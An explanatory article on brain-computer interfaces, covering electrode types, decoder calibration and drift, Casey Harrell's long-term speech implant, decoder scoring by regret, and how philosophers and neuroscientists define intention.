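# Tuning brain-computer interfaces to individual users' values and intentions

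## What is a brain-computer interface, and what could it be fitted to?

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into an output such as text, speech or the movement of a machine. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain. Jacques Vidal, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, coined the term in 1973, and in 1977 he used electrical activity recorded from the scalp to move a cursor-like shape through a maze on a screen. Implants in people followed in the 1990s. Most of the work since then has been for people who think clearly but can no longer move or speak as they intend because of a spinal cord injury, a stroke, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that damages the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement.

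Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, define a basic BCI as a system that decodes "the user's mental state or intention" and maps it to the action of a device. That phrase covers both an attempt to bend a finger and the wish to live long enough to meet a grandchild. Engineers have built nearly every working BCI around states like the first. But as software does more of the work of turning brain signals into actions, it matters more which of the user's mental states those actions should match.

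### One signal, from electrode to action

Suppose a man with ALS can no longer speak clearly or use his hands. He has electrodes in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. A month ago he resolved to quit smoking, but this evening he tries to say, "Get me a cigarette."

A speech brain-computer interface (BCI) can work from a person's attempt to speak, even when hardly any sound comes out. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used one at home, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, Harrell and Card describe how he writes by attempting to speak and to move a cursor. The attempts never reach his muscles, but they produce distinctive activity in his motor cortex, where four arrays of tiny electrodes record it.

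Each electrode records a voltage that changes from one millisecond to the next, and most of that variation is unrelated to the word "cigarette". Software therefore reduces the recording to a smaller set of informative numbers, called features. For electrodes inside the brain tissue, a typical feature is how often the neurons near one electrode fired during the last few hundredths of a second. An algorithm called the decoder then uses the features to estimate what the user is trying to do. In a speech BCI, the estimate is usually a set of probabilities over speech sounds or words.

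Those probabilities often leave several candidates open. An assistance layer then picks one. This layer is software that runs after the decoder and completes, corrects or carries out what the decoder only partly specifies. It relies on a prior, which is how likely each candidate was before the current brain signal arrived. If "coffee" follows "get me a" far more often than "cigarette" does in the training text, the layer may well turn an unclear "cigarette" into "coffee". Assistance can also go far beyond correcting a word. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that one volunteer with an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, uses the chatbot Grok to suggest and draft replies. An assistant with access to a phone could order the cigarettes for the user.

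The last part of the chain is the output, such as a synthetic voice, text on a screen or a robotic arm. The man hears or reads the result, and this feedback closes the loop. If the screen shows "coffee", he can attempt the word again a little differently. Over weeks, his brain activity and the decoder can adapt to each other, which researchers call co-adaptation. Feedback can also bypass the eyes and ears. Edelman and colleagues mention touch signals on the body and several ways of stimulating the brain directly.

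### What different electrodes can pick up

The position of the electrodes limits what the rest of a brain-computer interface can do. The least demanding option for the user is electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. EEG is cheap, temporary and needs no surgery, so researchers have run studies with thousands of participants. Current wireless or dry-electrode headsets offer up to 128 channels with more than 2,000 samples a second, but these channel counts somewhat overstate the detail recorded, because each channel picks up the averaged firing of huge populations of neurons, blurred by the skull. Walking or turning the head distorts the signal further.

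Some patterns can still be detected despite the blurring. When a person moves a hand or imagines doing so, rhythms of 8 to 13 and 14 to 30 cycles per second weaken over the opposite side of the brain. The usual measure of this change is 100 × (A − R) / R, where R is the power of the rhythm in a reference period and A is its power during the attempt. A fall from 10 units to 6 gives −40 percent, and a decoder can use a drop like that to tell a left-hand attempt from a right-hand one. Spelling systems often use a different brain response, called the P300. The user watches a grid of, say, six by six characters whose rows and columns flash in random order, and the brain produces a P300 when the flash includes the character the user is attending to. The row and column that evoke it identify the character. The man who wants a cigarette could ask for one this way, one letter at a time, though he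 could only pick from what the designers had put in the grid.

Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain, which avoids the blurring caused by the skull. Edelman and colleagues place ECoG in a middle position because it covers more of the brain than electrodes in the tissue do, but in less detail, and allows wireless transmission. Paralysed people have walked again with one such implant, WIMAGINE, combined with either a robotic exoskeleton or spinal cord stimulation. ECoG requires an operation through the skull.

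The company Synchron makes a brain implant that doctors can place without opening the skull. The implant, called the Stentrode, is a stent with electrodes on it, which doctors thread through the jugular vein into a large vein at the top of the brain. From there the electrodes mostly reach tissue in the cleft between the two hemispheres, where the motor cortex controls the feet, so users select items on a screen by imagining a foot movement. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese-language analysis of the company, reports that ten people have received the first-generation device, one of them for more than five years. It adds that better AI can hardly make up for brain activity that the electrodes did not capture, a limit that applies to every recording method.

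Electrodes that penetrate the brain tissue give the finest detail. They can register individual neurons or small clusters at hundreds of sites, and they have enabled the most precise control of robotic arms and much of the progress in decoding speech. However, they require brain surgery, and their signal tends to deteriorate over the years. Edelman and colleagues add that such implants often need a wired connection to outside hardware. Newer devices are fully implanted and wireless, but they still cover little of the brain. Four arrays in the motor cortex can very closely follow an attempt to say "cigarette", but they weren't placed there to record a month-old resolution to quit smoking, and they probably don't.

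In *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, Tu (2026) reviewed the medical risks of implants in brain tissue, on the brain's surface and in veins. The published harms include neurological and wound complications around surgery, and the loss of functions participants had come to depend on. Because the cohorts are small, sometimes overlap and rarely have complete long-term follow-up, Tu does not conclude that any of the designs is generally safe.

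### Reading and stimulating

The devices described so far read from the brain, taking a measurement and acting on the outside world. A stimulating device delivers energy, usually an electric current, to the brain. Doctors have used stimulation for decades, for example deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), from the tracking site BCI Intel, puts the number of people with commercial implants of this kind above 200,000, though the site's figures should be treated with some caution.

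Some devices both measure brain activity and stimulate the brain. In closed-loop stimulation, the device adjusts its stimulation in response to the activity it measures. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) describes a stroke patient whose implant, made by the German company CorTec, stimulates his brain to support recovery and also lets him control a computer. CorTec's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of one implant doing both. Maryam Shanechi, an engineer at the University of Southern California, is working towards systems that would track the symptoms of psychiatric illness in brain activity, stimulate in response, and measure the effect.

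The difference affects what counts as a good fit. When a reading device misreads the smoker, his wishes stay the same and he can object. If an implant damped his craving, he would stop asking for a cigarette, and it would be odd to call that a decoding success or a decoding error. Whether the implant had helped him would depend on whether he endorsed the change, but if his doctors asked him afterwards, his answer would come from the brain the implant had altered. No current speech BCI does anything like this, but hardware for reading and for stimulating is starting to be built into the same device.

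### Human use in late 2026

As of November 2025, roughly 90 people had received an implanted BCI to control assistive technology over two decades, according to Scientific American, and no such device was approved for general clinical use. Both the count and the approval status have since changed.

The figure of 90 is hard to replace precisely, but 110 to 150 people seems a fair guess for December 2026. Jovanovic, Yusuf and colleagues searched the medical literature and identified 80 unique participants across 112 studies, but studies are published some time after the surgery. BCI Intel estimated about 100 people in March 2026, including 21 with Neuralink's device. By November, Neuralink reported more than 30. Another 32 people took part in trials of a Chinese implant called NEO, and it is unclear whether the March estimate includes them. The guess for December excludes patients who had electrodes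 on the brain only during an operation, and the many thousands of people who own EEG headsets that score their focus or tiredness.

NEO, made by Neuracle Technology of Shanghai, is a BCI implant with electrodes that rest on the membrane covering the brain. The electrodes pick up activity when the patient thinks about moving a hand, and a decoder turns this activity into commands for a robotic glove. China's regulator approved NEO on 13 March 2026. On 13 July, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted it in a man who had lost the ability to grip in a car accident ten years earlier. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) calls him the first person in the world to receive a commercially approved BCI implant.

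NEO is only for people aged 18 to 60 who have quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury in the neck and cannot grasp (Gong, 2026, *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*). Liu (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, cautions that the approval does not mean widespread commercial use, and that companies have yet to show that their devices stay reliable, consistently improve patients' lives and can be sold at a workable price. A second Chinese implant, from the Shanghai firm NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July (Qi, 2026, *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*).

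The United States has not approved any implanted BCI of this kind for sale. In November 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, which the company describes as the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a regulator uses to decide whether a product can be sold. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the implant is still investigational and that even a successful trial would not guarantee approval. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active studies on controlling computers and robotic arms and on decoding speech, as well as an upcoming study on restoring vision.

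Other American developers are at earlier stages or have run into trouble. Paradromics (2026), a Texas company whose implant records individual neurons, announced in September that its first participant had spoken in real time and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. Synchron, which had looked closest to approval a year earlier, stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation Stentrode on 12 November because of a fault in the lead that connects the stent to the electronics elsewhere in the body. According to Huxiu, Synchron says that it has found no safety problem and that the FDA did not ask for the pause.

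### Command, intention, goal, value

All these trials have roughly the same goal of making the device do what the user is trying to make it do at that moment. For the man with the cigarette, that intention is only one of four things engineers could try to fit the interface to.

A command is a single output the user is trying to produce now, such as a cursor movement or a word. His command is the sentence "Get me a cigarette." Regardless of how smoking affects his health, the BCI succeeds if the synthetic voice says that sentence and fails if it produces a request for coffee instead.

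An intention is a plan the user has settled on, whether for the next second or for next week, though what makes a brain state an intention is disputed. Here he has two conflicting intentions, to smoke tonight and to have quit. Decoding the sentence perfectly serves tonight's plan but works against the older one. He also may not plan to smoke at all, since he could use the same words as a joke or to ask on behalf of a visitor.

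The plan usually serves a goal, the outcome the user hopes it will bring about. A user who asks for a cigarette may want to calm down after a bad day, or he may miss the ten minutes on the balcony with his brother, who smokes. A nicotine patch would calm him somewhat but wouldn't give him time with his brother. An assistance layer that aimed at goals could be more useful than one that only transcribed, but it would have to work out which goal the user had, and the request alone fits several.

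A value, finally, is something the user cares about and would still endorse on reflection, unlike a passing desire. The man's resolution to quit smoking does not establish that his values favor quitting, or that an interface fitted to them would silently withhold his request. His disease may well kill him before tobacco does, and on reflection he might decide that the resolution was a mistake. He very probably also values making such decisions himself. A smoker who can walk to the shop can break a resolution, but this man cannot if the interface withholds his request, so a device he accepted to regain some control over his life would have taken some away.

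So giving him the cigarette he asked for may leave him worse off by his own standards, while refusing could protect his lungs but go against something he cares about more. One compromise would be to let him tell the system, on the day he quits, to remind him once and then do as he says. When the voice speaks to his brother, his brother can answer, "I thought you'd stopped?", and they can sort it out. Literal obedience is harder to defend when an assistant places the order itself, because that conversation doesn't happen.

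Developers already face a mild version of this choice. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, told Scientific American that AI has added a "dial" with which users can trade agency for speed. Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, wants the law to give developers a fiduciary duty, like a physician's or a lawyer's, to act in the user's best interests. That duty would protect users from a company that served itself, but a user's best interests can differ from his values. The man's values, in the sense used here, are his own, whereas a doctor may judge that not smoking is in his best interests whatever he thinks.

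The four levels also differ in how anyone could check them. Researchers have commonly tested speech BCIs with copy tasks, in which they choose the sentence and therefore know the right answer. Once Paradromics' participant began choosing her own words, only she could tell whether the output was correct, though she could tell immediately. Even at this level, Jovanovic and colleagues name the lack of standardised, clinically meaningful outcome measures as a main obstacle to bringing implants into care. No copy task exists for the resolution to quit smoking. Someone would have to ask the man, probably more than once, and his answer might differ between morning and evening.

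## How does an interface learn to read one person's brain?

A decoder learns from recordings of brain activity labeled with what the user was trying to do. The recordings have to come from that user, because two people who attempt the same word produce different electrical activity, and surgeons can't place electrodes beside the same neurons in two brains. Engineers call this process "calibration."

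### Learning from known actions

Calibration usually begins with a screen showing the user an action to attempt, such as saying a sentence or moving a cursor to a dot. Electrodes record the user's brain activity during the attempt. Software stores features of the recording with the action shown, which serves as their label. With enough of these pairs, a fitting procedure adjusts the decoder's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The decoder can then run on unlabeled activity.

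With speech, the sentence on the screen doesn't show which moment of the recording belongs to which sound. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, trained a decoder that estimates the probability of each speech sound every 80 milliseconds. Their training method automatically aligns the recording with the sentence, so nobody has to mark where each sound begins. A language model then turns the sounds into words, guided by what people usually say.

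Two earlier speech systems needed about 17 hours of recordings and still got roughly one word in four wrong. Card and colleagues (2024) reported that Casey Harrell's system was useful on the first day he tried it, 25 days after his operation. Brain foundation models, which are trained on many people's recordings and then adapted to one person, might shorten calibration further.

### The Kalman filter

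For cursors, engineers have long used the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for tracking something that moves when the measurements are noisy. It combines two models. The state model describes how the intended velocity changes from one moment to the next:

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Here xₜ is the velocity the user intends at step t, A sets how much of the previous velocity carries over, and wₜ is a random change. The observation model describes how brain activity depends on that velocity:

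yₜ = H xₜ + qₜ

The features, such as the firing rate near each electrode, make up yₜ. H contains how much each feature changes with velocity, and qₜ is noise. Calibration provides x from the labels and y from the recordings, so software can choose the A and H that minimize the squared errors. It then calculates W and Q, the variances of w and q, from the remaining errors.

Once it is running, the filter predicts the velocity mₜ from its previous estimate x̂ₜ₋₁, and calculates how uncertain that prediction is:

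mₜ = A x̂ₜ₋₁

Sₜ = A Vₜ₋₁ Aᵀ + W

It then compares the recorded activity with the activity it would expect at the predicted velocity, and corrects the prediction by a share of the difference:

Kₜ = Sₜ Hᵀ (H Sₜ Hᵀ + Q)⁻¹

x̂ₜ = mₜ + Kₜ (yₜ − H mₜ)

The gain, Kₜ, determines how far a new recording can move the estimate. The next step uses the remaining uncertainty, Vₜ = (I − Kₜ H) Sₜ, where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

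For example, a single neuron might fire 2 extra spikes per second for each unit of rightward velocity, so H = 2. The filter predicts a velocity of 4 with an uncertainty of 1, so it expects 8 extra spikes, but the electrode records 12. If the noise has a variance of 4, the gain is 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25 and the new estimate is 4 + 0.25 × (12 − 8) = 5. If the noise has a variance of 36, the gain falls to 0.05 and the new estimate is only 4.2. The prediction is a prior, and the output depends on it more when the recording is noisier.

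### Labels for an aim nobody can see

The fitting step needs the user's intended velocity at every moment, but a paralysed user has no hand movement to measure. For a first calibration, researchers can let the computer move the cursor and ask the user to imagine steering it. The resulting decoder is rough, so when the user steers with it, the cursor's path includes the decoder's mistakes. A decoder refitted to that path would repeat them.

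In 2012 Vikash Gilja and colleagues at Stanford University published a way around this problem, called ReFIT, which they had tested in monkeys. It assumes that the user is always trying to go straight to the target. Suppose the decoder outputs a velocity of (3, 4), or 3 units to the right and 4 up, while the target lies directly to the right. ReFIT keeps the speed, √(3² + 4²) = 5, but turns the direction towards the target, so the label becomes (5, 0). If the cursor is already on the target, the label is (0, 0), since the user presumably wants to stay there. Software then refits the Kalman filter to the corrected labels.

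The method also worked in people. In *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, participants moved a cursor with a ReFIT Kalman filter while a separate algorithm detected their clicks.

ReFIT's assumption is good when the screen shows a single target and the user has agreed to hit it. But suppose he was aiming at something straight above the cursor, with an intended velocity of (0, 5). The decoder's (3, 4) was about 37 degrees off, and the "corrected" label is 90 degrees off. One such label hardly matters among thousands. But if a fifth of the labels for his "up" activity pointed right, a decoder that averaged them would output (1, 4), and his cursor would veer 14 degrees to the right whenever he aimed up. Researchers who scored the decoder by the same assumption might not notice, because their test would count some of his accurate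 upward movements as errors.

An ordinary computer screen has dozens of possible targets. Software can label each movement there by assuming that the user was aiming all along at whatever he clicked next. The man who had resolved to quit smoking might steer towards an "order cigarettes" button, then decide against it and close the page. The software would then label the whole movement as an attempt to reach the close button, and the training data would record his change of mind as a decoding error.

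In *A Real-Time Brain-Machine Interface Combining Motor Target and Trajectory Intent*, Shanechi, Williams and colleagues (2013) decoded the target of a movement as well as its path. The interface then doesn't have to assume a target during use, but a target decoder has to learn from trials in which the target is known.

Harrell's speech system gets many of its labels from him. After each sentence he can correct the text and rate it, and the software retrains the decoder in the background on the sentences he has marked as correct. He knows what he meant, so this is better evidence than an assumption about where he was heading. The method favours sentences the decoder already gets right, because a badly garbled one enters the training data only if he repairs it. In answers that Card and colleagues published with the study, he estimates that he can repair a sentence completely about 30 to 40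 percent of the time. The background retraining had a major bug until day 412 after his operation, and accuracy rose as soon as the researchers fixed it.

### Signals drift, and users learn

Even a well-fitted decoder goes out of date. Electrodes shift slightly in the tissue, and the body's reaction to them can change what they pick up. In the one-neuron example, if the neuron's resting rate rose by 4 spikes per second, every update would push the estimate 1 unit further to the right, even though the user's intention hadn't changed. Recalibration corrects this by fitting the decoder to new data.

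Harrell's signals have been fairly steady. After 19 months, more than 90 percent of the electrodes on each array still picked up firing neurons. Card and colleagues also compared the pattern of activity across each array on different days, using a measure that is 1 for patterns of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones. On three of the four arrays, it stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech anyway. The decoder learns a small correction for each day, and Harrell starts the morning with zero to 20 practice sentences. Harrell and Card say his morning exercises take about five minutes. The cursor decoder doesn't retrain in the background, so he recalibrates it himself with a short game when he notices his control slipping.

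Signals also change within a day. They weakened when Harrell was sleepy, and decoding tended to get worse. When he dozed off with the decoder running, it occasionally detected speech he wasn't attempting and produced nonsense. On 37 percent of the days he used the system independently, the researchers counted at least five decoded sentences from times when he was apparently very tired or asleep. They identified these mainly because the eye tracker had lost his gaze and he hadn't rated the result. The decoder can't reliably distinguish these periods from attempted speech.

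The user changes too, partly by learning. Harrell first used his voice when he attempted to speak, then switched to moving his face silently because it was less tiring, and his speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. He was supposed to click by trying to squeeze his right hand, but he eventually stopped thinking about the hand and just tried to click. Another participant, T18, typed by attempting finger movements and went from 30–40 to 110 characters a minute. According to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*, the decoder's design stayed the same, daily recalibration only compensated for changes in the signals, and decoding accuracy hardly changed. Most of the gain therefore probably came from T18's practice.

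When the brain and the decoder both adapt, they can interfere with each other. Suppose a cursor veers 10 degrees right. The user learns to aim 10 degrees left, and overnight the software corrects the same error. In the morning, the cursor veers 10 degrees left. Constant recalibration may also leave the brain with less to learn. In an EEG experiment, *De novo brain-computer interfacing deforms manifold of populational neural activity patterns*, participants' brain activity adapted to a fixed decoder but not to one that researchers kept recalibrating.

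Changing the decoder seems to disrupt speech less than cursor control. Cursor users constantly correct their aim, so they notice any change in how the cursor responds. Harrell's words appear about a fifth of a second after he attempts them, and the system finalizes the sentence only when he has finished. When the researchers replaced his speech decoder with a completely different design around day 600, they saw no temporary drop in accuracy, though they didn't test this by switching back and forth between the two.

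In a study published in *Nature Neuroscience* in June 2026, Erica Busch and colleagues investigated what a brain can readily learn. Healthy young adults steered a video-game character with a joystick while lying in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. From these scans the researchers estimated each person's neural manifold, the limited range of patterns in which that person's brain activity naturally varies. Dalton (2026) explains in *Scientists Let People Play Video Games Using Only Their Thoughts* that the researchers then took away the joystick and tried three ways of turning brain activity into steering, one per session. Participants gained control in less than an hour when the steering followed their strongest natural pattern. They could also learn to steer with a weaker natural pattern. They made little or no progress when the steering required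 activity outside the manifold.

*Learning along the manifold of human brain activity via real-time neurofeedback* (Busch, Fincke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference version, describes the method in more detail. The 20 participants' brain activity at first controlled only 20 percent of the steering, and the software raised or lowered that share after each attempt depending on how well they did. As they improved, their brain activity lined up more closely with the pattern that moved the character.

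The result could make calibration faster. Earlier fMRI systems sometimes took ten sessions, and about a third of participants never learned to use them. But a single session isn't enough to show that a pattern can't be learned. Aaron Batista, whose team found the same limit in monkeys in 2014, describes building new ensembles of neurons as "a slow, gradual process" in the University of Pittsburgh's *A Pittsburgh discovery about learning comes full circle* (2026). In the conference version, the hardest mapping also used the component of brain activity that varied least, so some of the difficulty may have come from a weak signal.

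### Casey Harrell's two years at home

Harrell's system has 256 electrodes in four arrays. In the 678 days after his operation he used it for more than 3,800 hours. At first a researcher had to be present, and Harrell averaged 3.7 hours on the days he used it. From day 281 his carers could connect and start the equipment themselves, which takes about 20 minutes. After that his average rose to 9.5 hours, and he used the system on 364 of 397 days. He produced 183,060 sentences, almost two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to Nature Asia's *Neuroscience* (2026).

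Harrell and the researchers also adapted the software around the decoder to him. *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (2026) describes designing a speech and cursor BCI with one user over a long period. At Harrell's request, the team added a "one word wrong" button to his rating screen. Later it added a privacy mode in which the system saves no data. He can navigate with his eyes or with a brain-controlled cursor, and which works better depends on the task. On a grid of small squares, the cursor transmitted 2.90 bits per second, compared with 0.80 for his gaze. On large squares, his gaze was faster, at 2.59 bits per second compared with 1.67 for the cursor. He mostly uses his eyes for the BCI's own large buttons and the cursor for his personal computer.

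In the study's tests, the system got more than 99 percent of words right. At home, Harrell rated 92 percent of sentences at least mostly correct. The first figure counts words and the second counts sentences, so the difference doesn't mean that accuracy fell when he went from tests to conversation.

The 99 percent test figure is word accuracy in copy tasks, from sessions in which he used his voice and averaged 30.6 words a minute. When he attempted the test sentences silently, as he prefers to do at home, accuracy was 96.5 percent at 49.7 words a minute. Combining the headline numbers to conclude that he talks at 56 words a minute with 99 percent accuracy would therefore be a mistake.

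The home figure is for whole sentences, so a single wrong word makes a sentence count as imperfect. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If a decoder gets 96.5 percent of words right and its errors fall at random, an 11-word sentence has a 0.965¹¹ chance of being perfect, or about 68 percent. At home, 53.3 percent of his sentences were perfect straight away. He corrected another 12.9 percent, usually by changing one or two words, so about two thirds ended up exactly as he meant them. He rated a further 26.1 percent mostly correct.

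Harrell rates a sentence "mostly correct" when at least two thirds of its words are right. By that standard, "Get me a coffee" would be mostly correct even if the user had tried to say "Get me a cigarette", because three of the four words match. He gave that rating to "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", but the published table doesn't include what he had tried to say, and the researchers had no independent record of it. He told them that he pressed the wrong rating button for fewer than 1 percent of sentences, which they also couldn't check.

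He also suspects that most of the completely wrong sentences came from "my obsession about trying to get the exact right word". If so, the system failed most often when he cared most about the wording, and a percentage that weights all sentences equally would not show this. The rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what he wants from the system, and software that adapts to improve a proxy can work against the user's lasting goals (neuroadaptive overfitting).

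The study is strong evidence that calibration can keep a speech BCI useful for years, but it included only one man. His implant still connects by wires through his skin to computers that fill a cart too bulky to take out of the house.

### Scoring a decoder when the goal is hidden

Harrell can read a sentence and reject it, but someone steering a robotic arm may have no finished output to check until the arm has moved. The arm's software has to act while it is still inferring the user's goal from a series of unreliable decoder outputs.

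Kim, Ballyk and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that accuracy is a poor way to score a decoder. In their model, the user has one fixed goal. At each step the decoder outputs a goal, sometimes the wrong one, and a planner moves the robot towards the goal that is most likely given all the outputs so far. They measure failure by regret, which is how much further the robot is from the true goal than it would be if the planner had been given that goal at the start, summed over all steps.

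Suppose a robotic arm can fetch tea, coffee or water. One decoder always recognises water, but picks tea or coffee at random when the user wants either of them. A second decoder is right two thirds of the time for every drink and splits its errors evenly between the other two. Both are 67 percent accurate. With the second decoder, the planner can identify the right drink by waiting for more outputs and choosing the most frequent one. With the first, waiting doesn't help the planner distinguish tea from coffee, because both produce the same mix of outputs.

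To capture this difference, Kim and colleagues start with the confusion matrix, a table in which Cᵢₘ is the probability that the decoder names goal m when the user wants goal i. For each pair of goals i and j they calculate the Chernoff information, a measure of how easily repeated outputs can tell the two apart. If the decoder gives an output at every step, it is

Γᵢⱼ = −log min Σₘ Cᵢₘ^(1−s) Cⱼₘ^s

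where the minimum is over values of s between 0 and 1. After t outputs, the chance that the planner prefers j when the user wants i is at most e^(−tΓᵢⱼ). Adding up these chances over all steps and rival goals, and averaging over the n goals the user might have, gives the paper's score:

U = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ 1 / (e^Γᵢⱼ − 1)

U is an upper limit on the expected number of steps the planner spends pursuing the wrong goal. For the evenly mistaken decoder, the sum inside the logarithm is 5/6 for every pair of drinks, so e^Γ is 1.2 and U is 10. For the decoder that can't separate tea from coffee, Γ is zero for that pair, so U is infinite. Kim and colleagues prove that regret stays bounded when every pair of goals is distinguishable and otherwise grows in proportion to time, regardless of the decoder's accuracy.

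They also built five artificial decoders, each exactly 50 percent accurate, with one pair of goals increasingly hard to tell apart. Across the five, regret over 600 steps rose from 22.7 to 162.6. Their example with real data uses two decoders for one person's EEG. Both scored 35.1 percent on the validation data, but U was 99.4 for one and 170.5 for the other. On new data, the decoder with the worse U had 9.6 times as much regret.

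That EEG comparison is weak evidence because the two decoders were no longer equally accurate on the new data, at 48.3 and 34.7 percent, so accuracy may explain part of the gap. The validation data also contained only about 14 trials for each kind of imagined movement. In a larger EEG dataset, U identified the worse of two equally accurate decoders only 56 percent of the time, which is close to chance. It reached about 77 percent on image recognition and on a set of muscle and movement sensors, where the decoders used different kinds of information. Kim and colleagues expected this pattern because decoders that read the same signal tend to make similar mistakes. The score may therefore be more useful for choosing between an eye tracker and an EEG headset, for example, than between two decoders for the same headset.

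All the regret figures come from a simulated reaching task, which assumes that the decoder's errors are independent from one step to the next and that the user's goal never changes. The goal is hidden from the planner, but researchers still need to know it in some trials to fill in the confusion matrix. In those trials, they tell the user what to attempt.

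## Which brain signals count as an intention?

Nancy Smith played the piano until a car crash in 2008 left her paralysed from the neck down. Years later, a brain implant let her play simple melodies such as "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" by imagining that she was playing an on-screen keyboard. But to her it felt as if "the keys just automatically hit themselves without me thinking about it", Scientific American reports.

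Smith, who died in 2023, was among the first people to have electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex as well as the motor cortex. Richard Andersen, the Caltech neuroscientist who led the trial, has studied the posterior parietal cortex for decades and describes it as the place where plans to start movements begin. His explanation for the piano is that the system had learned from her brain activity while she imagined playing, so it could detect her intention to play a note hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to.

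It isn't clear whether the system acted on Smith's decisions or acted before she had made them. It played the tune she had chosen, but if she had changed her mind about a note during those few hundred milliseconds, the note might have sounded anyway. The answer depends on whether the early brain activity was already an intention or only something that usually comes before one.

### Plans, go-aheads and movements

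The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that intentions differ in kind from desires. Both can move a person to act, but a desire only influences what the person does, while an intention controls it. A person can want a cigarette without having settled whether to smoke one. Someone who decides in January to go to Boston in April has settled that she will go, so she stops weighing whether to go and starts working out how. She keeps to the plan unless she reconsiders.

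Elisabeth Pacherie, another philosopher, sorts intentions by how close they are to the action. A distal intention is a plan made ahead of time, like the trip to Boston. A proximal intention applies the plan to the present situation, and the person consciously monitors how it goes. A motor intention specifies the movement itself, mostly outside the person's awareness. In Smith's case, the distal intention was to play "Twinkle, Twinkle", the proximal one was to play this note now, and the motor one was to press with a particular finger.

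*Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* (Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues, 2012) applies these distinctions to BCIs. A wheelchair has to distinguish an intention to turn right immediately from one to turn right next Wednesday. If a user feels an urge to scratch a mosquito bite but has decided not to, his robotic arm shouldn't scratch it. His decision is an intention not to scratch, and a decoder that detected only that it concerned scratching could mistake it for an intention to scratch.

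Motor intentions can also occur without a proximal intention. Pacherie gives the example of a smoker who realises she is reaching for her cigarettes only after her hand has started moving. If the man who had resolved to quit used a robotic arm controlled by motor intentions alone, his habit might cause it to fetch the pack.

Brain imaging hasn't given engineers a single place to look for intentions. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues pooled 22 imaging studies, which together reported 303 peaks of intention-related activity across the brain. Only two clusters were statistically reproducible, both in the supplementary motor area, which helps prepare movements. The team suspects that the studies lumped different kinds of intention together.

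In Pacherie's terms, Smith's system carried out her distal intention to play the tune. It's less clear whether it also acted on her proximal intentions. If a proximal intention has to be conscious, the system acted before she had one. If it can begin unconsciously, the system may have detected a real intention before she was aware of it.

### Libet's clock

Benjamin Libet, a physiologist, tried to time the intention to move in the 1980s. His volunteers moved a hand whenever they felt like it while they watched a spot circle a clock face. Afterwards they reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Libet also recorded the readiness potential, a slow voltage change over the motor areas that can start more than a second before a spontaneous movement. The reported urge came much later, about 200 milliseconds before the muscles became active.

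Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary movement before the person is aware of wanting to move. There are good reasons to doubt that the readiness potential, the early brain activity he measured, marks a decision. If it does, a BCI that acts on it is just carrying out that decision promptly.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that much of the readiness potential comes from the way researchers average their data. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when nothing else prompts a movement, people may move when the drift crosses a threshold. Researchers line up the recordings by the moment of movement and average backwards from there. The average rises steadily because every recording in it ends with a crossing, and it leaves out similar rises that never reached the threshold. A BCI would detect those rises too, and if it acted on them, it would produce an output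 when the user hadn't decided anything.

Another objection is that the timing of a volunteer's hand movement has no consequences. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites recent experiments that seem to find no readiness potential before more deliberate choices. However, *To jump or not to jump* reports one before 192-metre bungee jumps that looked much like the one before one-metre jumps, so high stakes evidently don't abolish it. Still, the jumpers had presumably decided to jump before they reached the edge, so they were choosing only the exact moment, as in Libet's task.

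The clock is also a problem, since people have to match a vague inner event to the position of a moving spot. Andersen's claim about Smith has the same problem, because it also depends on timing the moment when she consciously tried.

*Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex* describes an experiment in which a tetraplegic person's implant moved their own hand by stimulating the muscles. Firing in the motor cortex largely coincided with the moment the person felt the intention begin, whereas neurons elsewhere in the frontal lobe can change their firing up to about 1.5 seconds earlier. The experiment had only one participant, and the timing relies on introspection. If the result holds up, the position of the electrodes partly determines whether a BCI acts at the same time as the felt intention or before it. That would fit Smith's experience with electrodes upstream of the motor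 cortex.

### Can people still cancel?

Libet thought that people could veto a movement after the readiness potential had begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a game that Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used to test this in 2016. Ten people sat in front of a light and a button on the floor. They won a point for pressing the button with a foot while the light was green and lost a point for pressing it after the light turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times. The researchers used the EEG from that stage to train a classifier to predict movements. In the two later stages, the classifier turned the light red when it detected that the person was about to move.

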